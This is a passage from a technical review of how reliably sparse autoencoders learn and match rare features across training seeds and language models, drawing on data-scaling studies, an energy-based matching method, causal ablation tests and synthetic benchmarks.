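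Failed training could explain part of the relationship between rarity and disagreement. A feature may fire rarely because it represents a rare concept, or because training failed and left it with a direction that few tokens activate. Failed features would tend to be rare and to differ between runs, even if SAEs learned every rare concept perfectly. Weights and firing counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

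### Does more training help?

If rare features fail to match because they have too few training examples, more training data should help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It uses the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the results for two types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, one that uses a sparsity penalty and one that keeps only the largest activations across each batch of tokens.

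| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, sparsity penalty | Shared with the reference, largest activations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not mean that an SAE's features are stable. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the features in the second type of SAE. Most features therefore had a recognisable counterpart long before their directions agreed closely.

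This supports the idea that features need many training examples, but Ghosh and colleagues do not break down their main results by firing rate. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens would fire about 50 times in the smallest training set and 5,000 times in the largest. Such features would probably gain most from the extra data, but the overall percentages could also rise because frequent features improve.

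The comparison is also between different amounts of data, not different random seeds. In two of the three matched pairs published as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. If the starting weights were independent, each pair would have at most about a 1 in 16,000 chance of sharing an index, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, separately seeded SAEs might agree less than these figures suggest.

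Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will eventually agree with enough data if training finds the best solution and only one set of features is best, ignoring the order in which the SAE lists them. If several sets reconstruct the activations equally well, two runs can still learn different ones no matter how much data they receive.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different starting weights. They called a feature unstable if no more than 5% of the other runs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

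Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens would fire 1.8 million times in the 1 billion tokens used for the main experiment, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain its instability. But many unstable features could be much rarer than this, since a few frequent ones can raise the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another explanation. Several features may lie in a region of activation space that has fewer dimensions than features. Each run can find the same region but divide it along different directions. In support of this, the main directions of the space covered by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs.

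One experiment used artificial data with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but each feature learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The experiment combined eight features at a time, and no feature was deliberately made rarer than the others, so features can be unstable without being rare.

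The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. In the main design, which keeps the 64 largest activations per token, 9.8% of features were unstable. The share fell to 0.3% in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty and a similar number of active features, although these reconstructed the activations less accurately. A low match rate may therefore reflect the training method more than the language model.

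### Measuring agreement by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues do not require each feature to have a single counterpart. Their method for comparing two SAEs has three steps:

1. Give each feature a weight equal to the average of its squared activation, which they call its energy. The weights in each SAE are scaled to add up to 1.
2. Give each pair of features a cost of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations over the text. The cost is 0 for proportional activations and 2 for features that never fire together.
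3. Find the cheapest way to move the weights of one SAE onto those of the other, with a small penalty that spreads the weights over several counterparts.

The method gives a fraction for each pair instead of a yes or no. In one small model, two features responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. A substantial part of the second feature therefore corresponded to something else.

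Suvorikova and colleagues group features by energy rather than firing count, so their results provide indirect evidence about rare features. A feature's energy is its firing rate times the average squared strength of its firings, so rare features usually have low energy unless they fire very strongly. In larger SAEs trained from different seeds, the lowest-energy group made up about 10% of the total energy but 28–40% of the total cost. The highest-energy group made up about 50% of the energy but only 16–29% of the cost.

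Low-energy features therefore agree much less between runs, relative to their weight. This result can't tell us whether the features are poorly learned or poorly measured, because the costs are computed from activations on a finite set of documents. Part of the cost could also come from the penalty in the third step, which makes the cost greater than zero even when an SAE is compared with itself.

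In their simulation with well-behaved data, 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 94.5–95.5% of the time. Coverage fell well below 95% when rare documents had a large effect on the result.

### Checking a match by removing the features

A causal check compares how two features affect the output instead of when they fire. The researcher removes one feature's contribution from the model's activations, runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes. They then do the same with the matched feature and compare the two changes.

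Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied this test to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He compared SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds and paired their features by decoder direction. If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Whatever the relative size of the two changes, this is possible only if the angle between them is 30 degrees or less.

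As a control, Li took 128 features in each setting and paired each one with another feature's match. Doing this three times produced 1,536 permuted pairs per setting.

| Setting | All matched pairs that passed | Matched pairs in the control sample that passed | Permuted pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 | 54 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 | 230 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |
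| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 of 2,560 | 356 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 |

None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, so the test rarely accepts unrelated features. But many matched pairs also failed, including some with very similar weights. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 did not pass. (The 512 pairs in the control sample are a different set.)

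#### What a causal check adds for rare features

A causal check can provide more information from a single firing than a correlation can. If two unrelated features each fire once, on the same token, their correlation is 1. But removing either feature changes many output numbers, and unrelated features would be unlikely to change all of them in nearly the same way. If the changes were equally large but perpendicular, the output error would be 2, eight times the limit.

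Much of this information is available without running the later layers. Li also calculated the error at the layer where he removed the features, which equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ the cosine of the two features' activations and r the ratio of their overall strengths. A chance match could have ρ = 1 and r = 1, but with a decoder cosine of 0.15 its error would still be 1.7. Using a limit of 0.25 for this error, Li mispredicted the full test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The shortcut works only when both SAEs belong to the same model, because decoder directions from different models can't be compared directly.

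Across language models, a researcher would have to compare how the features change the predicted next token instead. Even well-matched features can fail this test. Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic features might, because their activations agreed much better than their effects on the prediction. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against a match than a passed test is for one.

A causal check also doesn't solve the problem of non-separable pairs, such as the Lao feature and the broader one, because removing either feature might have the same effect on every sampled token.

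Li's results do not show how well the test works for rare features. He required each feature to be active on at least eight images in each of two sets of 500, and every sampled feature met this requirement. Even in the SAEs with the fewest active features, 76 of 3,072 were active at each position, an average firing rate of 2.5%. The permuted pairs were also easier to reject than the chance matches that a search for similar features would find, because nobody had selected them for firing on the same inputs.

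### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers never know the complete list of true features in a real model. Synthetic data avoids this problem because researchers choose the feature directions and firing rates. They then generate activations from these and check which features an SAE recovers. Because they know how often each true feature fires, they can also tell truly rare features from failed ones.

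Song and colleagues used such data to study the effect of limited dictionary size. They trained an SAE with only 80 features on data with 800 true features in ten groups, some more frequent than others. The number of SAE features devoted to a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most frequent group would get about 38 of the 80 features and the rarest, at a tenth of its frequency, only one or two. Rare features can therefore be missing because the dictionary is too small, even with enough training examples.

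Two runs can disagree even when both have found the true features, because an SAE with spare capacity can represent the same features in slightly different ways. A larger dictionary therefore does not necessarily make runs agree. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 equally frequent true ones. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77.

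In other simulations, SAEs also recover frequent features better than rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 true features and SAEs of the same size. When the features had different firing rates, every type of SAE tested recovered only the most frequent ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divided 16,384 true features into five groups by frequency. Changes to the training method, including steps to revive inactive features, improved recovery even among the rarest. This suggests that the training method, as well as feature rarity, limits what an SAE recovers.

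These studies measure whether an SAE recovers the true features. To count false matches directly, a researcher would need to go a step further:

1. Generate activations for two artificial models that have some true features in common and some that only one of them has.
2. Train an SAE on each and identify the true feature that each SAE feature represents.
3. Match the SAE features by activation correlation on a limited sample.
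4. Count how many high correlations join features that represent different true features, separately for each range of firing rates.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides much of what this would require. It has 16,384 known features with correlations and a hierarchy in which, for example, a feature for golden retrievers can fire only when the feature for dogs does. The benchmark can generate hundreds of thousands of samples per second on one GPU, so 100 million samples would take less than 20 minutes.

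The benchmark's standard version, however, is not suitable for studying very rare features. Its lowest base firing rate is 5 in 10,000, or 500 firings in a million samples, which is enough to rule out nearly all random coincidences. A researcher would have to lower some rates to around 1 in 1,000,000 and add bursts and repeated passages, because the benchmark draws samples one at a time and not as documents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed it to compare types of SAE, and no one appears to have used it, or similar data, to count false matches between rare features.

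### How much does each explanation account for?

There is good evidence that sparse autoencoders learn rare features less reliably. Song and colleagues found that weight similarity falls steadily as features become rarer, a difference that more evaluation tokens could not remove. The simulations also support this, and in them features cannot be rare only because training failed. Too few examples, too little room in the dictionary and the training method could all contribute, but existing experiments do not show how much each matters.

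For many moderately rare features, measurement error probably matters more than a real lack of sharing. The 2,542 features in Song and colleagues' second group fire between 2.4 and 54.1 times per million tokens, and their mean weight similarity is 0.742, so many of them have a close counterpart in another run. In a sample of a million tokens, like the one Wang and colleagues used, such features often fire too few times for a correlation to show this reliably. For features that fire only once or twice per million tokens, measurement error and a lack of sharing are both serious problems.

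None of this establishes that language models share rare features less than frequent ones. SharedSAE's closely matched rare features show that some rare features exist in several models, but not how common such features are. A direct test would compare two models, and two differently seeded SAEs on one of those models, using the same long token sample and the same ranges of firing rate. If rare features matched at 0.50 between seeds and 0.48 between models, nearly all of the disagreement would come from the SAEs. If they matched at 0.50 between seeds but 0.20 between models, and the gap for frequent features was small, the language models would probably differ in their rare features. Wang and colleagues made both kinds of comparison but did not report the results by firing rate.
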